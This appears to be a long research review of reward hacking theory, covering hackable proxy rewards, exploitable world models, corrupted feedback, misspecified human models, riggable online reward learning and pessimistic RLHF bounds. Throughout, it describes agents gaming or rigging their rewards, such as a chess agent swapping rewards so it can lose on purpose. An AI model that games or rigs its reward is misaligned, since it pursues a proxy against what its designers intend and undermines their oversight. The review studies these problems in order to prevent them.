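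One option is to keep only policies whose return is within ε of the best. In the cleaning example, the best possible return under the proxy (1, 1, 0) is 2. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.95 each, and always cleans the kitchen, has a proxy return of 1.9 and a true return of 2.9. If it starts cleaning the attic every time but stops cleaning the kitchen, its proxy return rises to 1.95 and its true return falls to 1.95. Both policies are within 0.1 of the proxy's maximum.

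The other restriction keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which choose one particular action in each state with probability at least δ. This doesn't help either. A robot that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. One that always cleans the attic, and also cleans the bedroom 1% of the time, has a return of 1.01 on both. When the robot never acted at random, the proxy was unhackable only because such pairs had equal proxy returns, and a 1% chance of cleaning an extra room is enough to give the worse policy the higher proxy return.

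Both sets contain open sets for any ε above 0 and any δ below 1, so the theorem applies to them. It also applies to the set of all policies within some small distance of a trusted reference policy. Staying near a reference policy can limit how much true return the agent loses, but it can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable.

### Finite sets of policies

The theorem does not apply when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, such as the cleaning robot's eight deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list, there is a proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to the true reward.

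One can find an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward by gradually changing the true reward until it becomes its own negative. By the end, every strict ranking has reversed, and a pair of policies can't reverse without first passing through a tie. At the first such tie, no pair has reversed yet, so the new reward is unhackable with respect to the true one, but the tie means that the two are not equivalent. With true values of (1, 1.5, 2), for example, raising the kitchen's value to 2.5 makes the kitchen alone tie with the attic and bedroom together. The proxy (1, 1.5, 2.5) is therefore safe, but any larger value for the kitchen is unsafe because it reverses that pair.

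The original theorem required only two policies with different occupancy measures. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, point out that two are not enough, because the first tie between them makes the reward trivial. The list must contain three policies whose occupancy measures do not lie on a single line. The paper describes the correction as minor and the new condition as easy to satisfy in practice.

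A simplification is harder to find because it has to preserve every existing tie. A simplification always exists if the true reward has no ties on the list, but some rewards have no simplification on the set of all deterministic policies.

This result holds only if the optimiser never uses a policy outside the list. Common training methods break this condition because they adjust action probabilities gradually, passing through stochastic policies on the way from one deterministic policy to another. A designer could instead write down some fixed policies and pick the one with the highest proxy return, but that would defeat most of the purpose of reinforcement learning.

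The theorem also shows only that a safe proxy exists. The method for finding one starts from the true reward, which the designers of a reward learning system don't have. As the list grows, there is also less room for error. A robot that can clean any combination of 20 rooms, each worth at most 2, has 1,048,576 deterministic policies with returns between 0 and 40. Some neighbouring returns must differ by less than 0.00004, so a very small mistake in the proxy could reverse their order.

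Some infinite sets of policies contain no open set, so they fall between the finite lists and the open sets. Skalse and colleagues give two examples, one in which a simplification survives and one in which the same change of reward fails, and they leave the general case unsolved. Describing an arbitrary policy takes |S|(|A| − 1) numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A neural network with fewer parameters than that can reach only a thin slice of policy space, which contains no open set. If each possible text counts as a state, this is true of every language model, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, though I would not take much comfort from that.

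 A proxy that someone chose without knowing the shape of that slice would probably be unhackable on it only by luck.

### Pairs that no optimiser would meet

Two rewards count as hackable because of a single pair of policies, even if training would never go from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues raise this objection and call their definition "arguably too strict". They are mainly worried about its symmetry. Complex behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return makes two rewards hackable, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way and then unlearn it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and instead ask that a proxy correlate with the true reward on a trusted policy's behaviour.

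The definition also doesn't depend on how much true return could be lost. With true values of (1, 1, 1), the proxy (1, 1, 0.99) is hackable, yet no change that raises its return can lower the true return by as much as 0.01. A robot that maximised this proxy would clean all three rooms and have zero regret. If the robot is deterministic, the proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable, but a robot that maximises it may leave the kitchen dirty, for a regret of 1. So unhackability is neither necessary nor sufficient for small regret. It only guarantees that training which raises the proxy return won't lower the true return.

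A fall in true return also does not always leave people worse off than they would be without the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing an agent with a baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed it. Suppose the robot with the proxy (1, 0, 0) switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic. Its true return falls from 2 to 1, but this is still better than having no robot if the house would otherwise stay dirty. An equally simple reversal could be a disaster in a different environment, and hackability does not distinguish the two cases.

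*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives some mathematical support for the objection. It studies policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning, which tends to make outputs more likely if their proxy reward is above the current average. If an output's proxy reward is wrong but below the starting average, training generally makes that output less likely, so the error is usually harmless unless the output was the best one available. Errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces also have little effect. Some errors even help, because training can concentrate on a mediocre output that starts out more likely than the best one, and then stall for an arbitrarily long time. Underrating the mediocre output can therefore speed up progress.

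These results assume a single prompt, a simplified kind of policy and exact gradients, and the one about rare outputs weakens quickly as training continues. It guarantees that training on the proxy and training on the true reward give policies within ε of each other up to time T, provided that the initial probability of the affected outputs is at most

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error in the reward and B is the length of the longest vector describing an output. With ε = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, the probability has to be below about one in 2.2 million for T = 1, and below one in 48 billion for T = 2. Rare outputs might well stay harmless for longer than this, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

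Skalse and colleagues refuse to assume anything about the path of training. In support, they cite a simulated running robot, Half-Cheetah, for which better tuning of the training process led to a cartwheeling gait that scored so well it broke the simulator. They are also concerned that simple behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return could appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy, only for the true return to fall as optimisation continues.

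In a 2022 experiment by Pan and colleagues, optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. That seems a fair measure of how well hackability predicts actual hacking, since nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable but only some cause trouble in a given training run. The theorem is still a serious obstacle to a guarantee, because it means that a designer can't get one by making the reward more accurate unless the reward ranks policies exactly right. Otherwise, the guarantee has to limit the policies or the optimisation, or tolerate small losses.

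### Errors in a learned world model

The same problem arises when the reward is perfect but the agent's model of its environment is inaccurate. Many agents learn a world model, which predicts the next state after each action, and then plan or train inside it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a world model exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in the real environment.

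The proof for rewards does not extend to differences between transition models. It relies on each policy having a single occupancy measure, with both returns linear in it. When the transition models differ, each policy has two occupancy measures, one in the model and one in reality, so the two returns can't be compared as linear functions on a shared space.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues work with the action probabilities instead. A policy's return is a ratio of polynomials in these probabilities, so it changes smoothly, and at almost every policy it has a direction of fastest increase. If this direction differs between the model and reality, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. If the direction is the same throughout an open set of policies, however small, the model and reality must rank all policies identically because these functions are smooth. An imperfect world model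 is therefore exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless it ranks policies exactly as reality does, or all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. As before, keeping only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this. The proof also covers rewards and includes Skalse and colleagues' theorem as a special case.

The existence theorem for finite lists of policies does not hold here. In one counterexample with three policies, every possible transition model ranks them in the same order, so no model blurs some distinctions between them while keeping others. This counterexample is harmless, since no model can mislead the agent about those policies. Nobody yet has a simple test for which models are unexploitable on a finite list.

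Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore relax the definition. A model is ε-exploitable only if the two returns disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each: one policy is better by more than ε in the model, and worse by more than ε in reality. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions, measured as the biggest difference in probability that the model and reality assign to any set of next states after any action. The agent's effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead it cares about, is 1/(1 − γ). The model is not ε-exploitable, on any set of policies, as long as this horizon is at most

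H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

H is called the safe horizon. With ε = 1, it is 11 steps for an error of δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001, so making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold. As a rougher rule, any horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe.

No bound that uses only δ and ε can be tighter than this formula, as a two-state example shows. The agent earns 1 per step in the first state and nothing in the second, which it can never leave. One action keeps it in the first state for certain, and the other carries a 1% risk of moving it to the second. The world model swaps the two actions. With γ = 0.99, the safe action has an expected return of 100 and the risky one about 50, so an agent that trusts the model loses about half its return because the model's transition probabilities are off by one percentage point.

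Most models do not reach the worst case. In two exploitable examples with γ = 0.9, the largest actual disagreements were 0.66 and 4.35, while the exact formula gave upper limits of 8.79 and 8.52. The rough rule gave limits of 81 and 64, which are uninformative because no return in these examples can exceed 10.

Unlike plain unhackability, the safe horizon leads to a bound on regret. Over that horizon, each policy's return in the model differs from its real return by at most ε, so the policy that looks best in the model has a regret of at most 2ε. But δ is the largest error over all states and actions. If the model is completely wrong about one action in one state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere. To use the formula, a designer has to know that the model is accurate even in states the agent has never visited.

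## Assuming more about the feedback and the human

A designer who cannot write an exact reward can try to get better evidence about it. The robot in the shower got its evidence only from a short-circuited sensor, but a person in the kitchen could have told it that showering was worthless.

### Judging a state from somewhere else

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* turns this idea into a theorem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so a fault there corrupts all the evidence about it. With decoupled feedback, the agent can also learn about a state from other states. While in state s, it receives a reading of the reward in a randomly chosen state s′, or a blank if it cannot observe that reward from s. Everitt and colleagues assume that errors depend on where the agent takes the reading. They call a state corrupt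 if at least one reading taken there is wrong and, as before, allow at most q corrupt states, all outside the safe set.

Their example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. The agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second.

| Feedback | Readings taken in state 1 | Readings taken in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
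| Decoupled | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | 0 and blank | blank and 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any pair of true rewards other than (0, 1) would mean that both states were corrupt, which the assumption forbids. The ordinary agent has one reading for each state, so it can rule out only (1, 0), which would make both readings wrong.

In general, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can travel between any two states and can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. A reading from a safe state is correct by assumption. Otherwise the agent takes a majority vote. If q is 2 and the agent has readings from five states, at least three are correct, which is a majority. With four, two wrong readings could tie with two correct ones.

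Under these conditions, the average regret per step of the Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward shrinks to zero, instead of staying close to the worst possible. The expected learning time is finite, but the proof's upper bound on it is about 21 trillion steps for an environment with 100 states, four actions and an average journey of at most five steps between states. The agent in the proof moves at random, so one that explored deliberately would presumably learn much faster.

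Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the theorem's conditions only if there is no corruption, since the agent can observe each state only from that state. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a reward from the actions of a person who knows it, does somewhat better. But an action mainly carries information about the states the person could soon reach, so too few states may provide evidence about a given state for a majority vote to work. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, all the evidence about which of two states a person prefers comes from the second state, where the agent always perceives the person as trying to stay. The person may prefer that state, or may be trying to leave while a fault makes the agent misread the action. The movements would be the same in either case. An agent that considers faults unlikely will stay in the second state forever,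 even if the person prefers the first.

Stories are more promising because an agent can hear them in many places and they can describe any state. Occasional careful evaluation by a person also works if it takes place in a laboratory where the designers have ensured the equipment is reliable. The laboratory is then a safe state, and one safe state is enough if the evaluator can assess every other state from there.

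These assumptions help more with faulty sensors than with mistaken people. A supervisor who wrongly believes that showers are good for robots will say so in every room, and the feedback will be corrupt in all of them. If a thousand stories share a prejudice, a majority vote among them won't remove it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational actions and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

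### How wrong can a model of a person be?

Behaviour alone cannot reveal how a person's actions depend on what they want, so the designer has to assume a model of this, and the model will never be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much damage a small error in the model can do.

In their setting, the reward depends on unknown numbers θ. The learner chooses the θ that makes the person's demonstrations most probable under the assumed model. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour. The divergence is zero when the two match, and large when the person often does things to which the model assigns very low probability.

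Their first result is that, if actions are continuous, even a tiny error in the assumed model of the person can make the learner get θ badly wrong. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as one likes, in every state and under every reward, but for whom the learner's squared error in θ is more than half of the largest possible squared distance between two values of θ.

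In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A θ near 0 makes low numbers rewarding, and a θ near 1 makes high numbers rewarding. The person's θ is near 0, and they behave as the model predicts, except that they overrate a tiny interval around 1, where their probability density is a billion times higher than it should be. If the dataset is a single choice of 1, the learner concludes that θ is near 1. Suppose the interval is a trillionth wide. By my arithmetic, the person then picks a number from it only about three times in 10,000, and the KL divergence is about 0.006. The learner's error therefore requires both a very strange bias and a very unusual choice, and Hong and colleagues regard such cases as unlikely in practice.

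Their positive result is a linear bound:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average is over the states the person visits. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.02, which corresponds to an error in θ of about 0.14.

The bound requires exactly one θ to fit the data best, and both the person's policy and the model to be strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means that as θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, once an action starts becoming less likely as θ rises, it cannot become more likely again.

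Simple cases violate this assumption, even though it sounds natural. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. In effect, going up gives access to two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, while another route leads to a prize worth 6.

Strong log-concavity also means that no two values of θ can produce the same behaviour in a state. If two did, every action would be more probable at the midpoint between them than at either value, and the probabilities would add up to more than 1. The condition therefore assumes away much of the difficulty of learning rewards from behaviour.

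Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases can cause. If a person misjudges how the environment works, and the errors in their transition probabilities for any action add up to at most Δ, the divergence is at most

2|A|R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. Their gridworlds have five actions, a γ of 0.98 and a largest reward of 3. With Δ = 0.01, the formula gives 750. The learner searched for θ between 1 and 4, so the squared error could never exceed 9, and the combined bound is informative only if c is above about 167. A bound can be linear and still be far too loose to use.

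The experiments went much better than one would expect from these numbers. In the gridworlds, the simulated person could head for a distant goal past lava or stop at a nearer, less valuable waypoint. Hong and colleagues made this person either short-sighted or overconfident about controlling their own movements, and varied the strength of the bias. Small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, where the learner had to infer the pad's position.

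They also collected Lunar Lander demonstrations from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards a policy that imitated these people. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, which left little room for ambiguity. A small error in θ also does not guarantee small regret. Hong and colleagues explain that some environments greatly amplify small disagreements between rewards, so they could not bound performance without knowing where the agent would act.

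### When behaviour fits several rewards

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward. Rewards are usually only partially identifiable, so several fit equally well even with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons.

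Some ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they apply the exponential choice formula, with rationality β, to the return each action would lead to if they acted optimally afterwards. Their policy then determines their reward up to two kinds of change: potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ only by these changes and multiplication by a positive number. A learner with the right model and unlimited data would therefore meet even the strict standard for an unhackable reward.

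But this holds only in the environment where the person acted. Suppose an action leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for each room, or of 2 for the first and 0 for the second, would produce the same behaviour. If someone locks the first room, so that the action always leads to the second, the action's value is 1 under one reward and 0 under the other.

The Boltzmann model is also robust to some errors. Doubling the rationality parameter β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, so a learner that misjudges how rational someone is infers the wrong reward scale but the right ranking. An error in the discount factor is more serious.

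Suppose two people are deciding whether to move to a new town. Anna would gain 97 from the excitement of arriving, then lose 3 in every later month. Ben would lose 97 from the upheaval, then gain 3 in every later month. Staying put is worth 0 to both. If their monthly discount factor is 0.97, the later months are worth 97 in total, so both are indifferent and behave identically. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 concludes that moving makes no difference to either. But at 0.98 the later months are worth 147, so Anna would lose 50 by moving and Ben would gain 50. With larger initial gains and losses, a smaller error in the discount factor could be just as harmful.

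This fits Skalse and Abate's conclusion that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. The problem is likely to arise in practice. Most methods assume a constant discount factor, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive behavioural research suggesting that people discount hyperbolically, meaning their discount rate falls with delay. It also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which inaccurate models of people caused large errors, but better models reduced them.

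Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues partly over how to measure the distance between two rewards. Hong and colleagues use squared distance, which is very small between rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action, even though these lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies identically. They call a model ε-robust to a kind of error if that error can never put the learned reward more than ε from the true one.

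The larger disagreement is about which true rewards a guarantee should cover. Anna and Ben behave identically despite having opposite rewards, and strong log-concavity excludes any such pair. Skalse and Abate's definition allows a designer to rule out some rewards in advance, but ruling out Anna's or Ben's would be hard to justify, since many ordinary decisions exchange an immediate gain or loss for a long series of small ones.

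### Rewards that the agent cannot influence

An agent that learns its reward while acting can choose what evidence to collect, and it may prefer evidence that points to a reward it can easily earn. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The child would earn a reward of 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask.

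Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions can do no more than reveal those facts. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) of each reward R in each environment μ such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where h is the full history of the agent's actions and observations, and the sum is over environments. If the parents always agree, the child's learning process is uninfluenceable, because either parent would reveal the same fact.

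The paper also defines a weaker property: a process is unriggable if no policy can change the reward that the agent expects, on average, to end up with. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child's process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because which parent the child asks can determine the career.

Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win, so that it will be rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent will make the swap.

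Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small gridworld with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They stipulated that the mother's answer was correct and compared two agents. The standard agent adopted the answer of whichever parent it asked first, while the counterfactual agent's reward was whatever the mother would say if asked.

| What the agent expects the parents to say | True reward, standard agent | True reward, counterfactual agent |
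|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each combination equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because its reward would not change until it asked. Going straight to the money would have been better under either reward. In the second, it avoided both parents, because without an answer it gave each career half the weight and could take the money and count it as worth 5. In the third, it asked the father, who was nearer, and was wrong whenever the parents disagreed.

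The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to telling an agent to pursue the reward that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

A considerable drawback of the method is that designers have to decide a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process can also be wrong. A child who always adopts the mother's answer cannot manipulate the choice of career, but will still end up with a bad one if the mother's advice is bad.

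### Screening new experience

An agent that has already learned roughly what people want can use that knowledge to check new experience before learning from it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduces such a method, MCVL, for agents that store their experience and repeatedly train on it.

When the agent observes a transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state), MCVL makes two copies of the agent. It trains one on the stored data and the other on the same data plus the new transition, for the same number of updates. It then simulates both resulting policies and scores them with the original agent's current estimate of return,

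r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ̂ₙ,

where r̂ₜ is the learned reward at step t, and Q̂ₙ is the learned estimate of all reward from step n onwards. The agent stores the new transition only if including it does not lower the score. To save time, MCVL normally runs this check only when the observed reward differs noticeably from the predicted one.

The guarantee assumes that the estimated return of each copy is within ε of its true return. MCVL then rejects any transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The factor of two arises because the estimator may overrate one copy by ε and underrate the other by ε. With exact simulation,

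ε ≤ [(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)] · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q,

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors in the learned reward and in Q̂. For γ = 0.99, n = 100, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_Q = 1, the bound on ε is about 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, so MCVL would catch any transition that lowered the true return by more than about 2.

That guarantee is useful for one decision, but it does not limit the total damage from thousands of accepted transitions. It also depends on a great deal of prior knowledge. If the estimator were within ε of the truth for every policy, one could choose the policy with the highest estimate, as with an accurate world model, without screening anything. MCVL has a weaker requirement, accuracy for only the two copies it compares, but nobody can confirm that this holds without knowing the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a small ε is not guaranteed,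 although they expect the two copies' errors to partly cancel.

The prior knowledge comes from clean seed data, a set of transitions that contains no reward hacking. For four gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this data in safe versions that left out whatever made the hack possible. For three simulated robot tasks, data from random behaviour was enough because it rarely triggered the hack. MCVL then performed about as well in all seven tasks as an agent trained on the true reward, while standard agents hacked the reward. Training the simulated robots with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

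The seed data were essential. In a gridworld where the agent had to push a box upwards, MCVL without pretraining did no better than a standard agent, whereas 300 steps of pretraining were enough in every run. An agent trained on a fixed reward model learned from the seed data, with no screening, also matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Screening helped where that model contained errors, and in one gridworld, removing the screening led to reward hacking.

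MCVL also depended on accurate simulation. In a tomato-watering task, stepping on a bucket made every tomato look watered, and MCVL avoided doing this only when its simulator tracked the tomatoes' real condition.

Clean seed data also cannot correct a reward that is wrong from the start. Opryshko and colleagues point out that a CoastRunners agent that had already learned to value the game's points would have no reason to reject experience that taught it to go in circles.

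## Assuming a known form of reward and data that cover good policies

Hong and colleagues could bound the error in a learned reward but not the resulting regret, because they didn't know where the agent would act. Researchers in statistical learning theory address this problem by assuming that the data cover the behaviour of at least one good policy. They also assume a formula for how people choose and a set of candidate rewards that includes the true one. Under these assumptions, they can prove a bound on regret that shrinks towards zero as people make more comparisons.

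Many of these theorems concern a language model that gives a single response to a prompt. A policy then assigns a probability π(y) to each response y. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before anyone optimises it against the learned reward.

### What the theorems assume

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that Christiano and colleagues used to fit their reward model, with the true reward, r\*, in place of the predicted one. Under this model, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can't show whether two responses are both good or both bad. Large differences are also hard to estimate from comparisons. People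 pick response A over response B 99.3% of the time if A's reward is 5 higher, and 99.995% of the time if it is 10 higher, so it would take hundreds of comparisons to tell these cases apart.

Realisability means that the true reward belongs to a class of functions that the designer fixes in advance. Zhu and colleagues use linear rewards, where the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the response, such as the numbers a language model computes just before its final layer. The weights are unknown. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows more general classes, including neural networks, but its bound grows with the size of the class.

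Coverage means that the data include enough of what a good policy would do. A number that measures this is called a concentrability or coverage coefficient. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use

C(π) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y),

where the sum is over all responses. The coefficient is 1 if π copies the reference policy, and larger values mean worse coverage. If π always gives one particular response, which the reference policy gives 1% of the time, C(π) is 100.

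### How a tiny average error becomes a large one

Designers usually fit a reward model to responses from the reference policy, so the error they can hope to make small is the mean squared error on those responses:

ε² = Σ π_ref(y) · (r̂(y) − r\*(y))²,

where r̂ is the learned reward. Optimisation then produces a different policy π, and the error in its estimated return is Σ π(y) · (r̂(y) − r\*(y)). To relate the two errors, divide and multiply each term by the square root of π_ref(y):

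Σ [π(y) / √π_ref(y)] · [√π_ref(y) · (r̂(y) − r\*(y))].

The squares of the left-hand factors add up to C(π), and the squares of the right-hand factors add up to ε². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of the products is at most the square root of the product of these two totals. Therefore

error in the estimated return of π ≤ √(C(π) · ε²).

This is a change-of-measure bound, since it turns an average over one policy's responses into a limit on the average over another's.

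Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in 10,000 times, and the reward model overrates that response by 1 but scores every other response correctly. The mean squared error ε² is only 0.0001. But a policy π that always gives this response has a coverage coefficient C(π) of 10,000, so the bound on the error in its estimated reward is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1. The actual error is also 1, so no general bound based only on C(π) and ε² could be tighter.

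Even simple optimisation can find such a response. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. With N = 10,000, the sample includes the overrated response with probability 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. If no other response has a higher learned reward, best-of-N returns it.

### Why pessimism needs less coverage

Plain maximisation picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimated return. Its regret against a good comparison policy π\* is at most the error in the estimate for π\* plus the error in the estimate for π̂. Data that cover π\* limit the first error. But nobody knows π̂ in advance, so limiting the second requires data that cover every policy the optimiser might choose.

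Pessimistic reward learning keeps every reward in the class that fits the data well enough. It judges each policy by the lowest return that any of these rewards gives it, and picks the policy for which this lowest return is highest. If J is the true return and Ĵ the pessimistic estimate, the regret against π\* is

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest pessimistic estimate. If the true reward is one of those that fit the data, the last bracket is also at most zero, since the lowest plausible return can't exceed the true one. That leaves the first bracket, which depends only on how well the data cover π\*. Poor coverage of a bad policy does no harm because it lowers that policy's pessimistic estimate.

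In the earlier example, suppose the overrated response has a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1. A good response, with a reference probability of 0.001, has a true reward of 0.9, and every other response has a true reward of 0.5. The learned reward is correct for all responses except the overrated one, but the designer knows only that the mean squared error is at most 0.0001.

| Policy | Estimated return | Coverage coefficient | Largest possible error | Lowest plausible return | True return |
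|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the overrated response | 1.00 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always give the good response | 0.90 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Copy the reference policy | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Plain maximisation picks the worst of the three policies, and pessimism picks the best. Pessimism doesn't remove the error, though. If policies that mix responses were also allowed, pessimism would pick one that gives the overrated response about 12% of the time, for a true return of about 0.79.

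Zhu and colleagues prove that plain maximisation can keep failing however many comparisons people make. Their example has four actions, which one can picture as soups with or without two features, chilli and parsley. A soup with neither has a reward of 0. Chilli lowers the reward by 1 and parsley raises it by 0.1, so the best soup has only parsley, with a reward of 0.1.

All but one of the n comparisons are between the two chilli soups, one with parsley and one without. In the remaining comparison, a person chooses between chilli soup and plain soup. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they pick the chilli soup about 27% of the time, even though it is worse. If they do, the fitted reward gives chilli a positive value, because no other comparison provides evidence about chilli. Simply maximising the fitted reward then leads to serving a chilli soup, for a regret of at least 1. More parsley comparisons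 provide evidence only about parsley, so the expected regret stays above 0.1 however large n is.

The pessimistic method subtracts a larger penalty from estimates for features the data cover poorly. Measured against plain soup, the penalty for chilli is √(n − 1) times the penalty for parsley, or 100 times as large after 10,001 comparisons. The method therefore avoids chilli, and its regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, apart from a constant factor, no method has a better worst-case rate when the data cover the best policy this well.

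They concede that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. They suggest that the common practice of penalising a language model for moving away from its original policy has a similar effect, and they see their theorem as a justification for that practice.

### Comparisons between whole courses of action

Zhan and colleagues extend the pessimistic method to tasks with many steps, where people compare whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Their algorithm keeps every reward in the class that makes the observed choices nearly as probable as the best-fitting reward does. It then chooses the policy with the largest guaranteed lead over the reference policy across these rewards. It has to use the lead because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

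With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's regret against a target policy is at most

√(c · C_r² · κ² · log(S/δ) / N),

where N is now the number of comparisons, S measures the size of the reward class, and c is a constant. To find the concentrability coefficient C_r, take each reward in the class and compute its error about how far the target policy leads the reference policy. Divide this by the reward's root-mean-square error on the kinds of comparisons in the data. C_r is the largest of these ratios, or zero if they are all negative.

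The number κ reflects how hard it is to judge large differences in reward from choices. For the Bradley-Terry model, it is 2 + exp(M) + exp(−M), where M is the largest possible reward. Raising M from 2 to 10 increases κ from about 9.5 to about 22,000. With everything else unchanged, the bound then requires about five million times as many comparisons to guarantee the same regret.

If the target policy is the reference policy itself, C_r is zero and so is the bound. With high probability, the new policy is therefore at least as good as the reference policy, and nearly as good as any better policy that the data cover. The first guarantee concerns safety and the second usefulness. The lazy method, which discards its data, would satisfy only the first.

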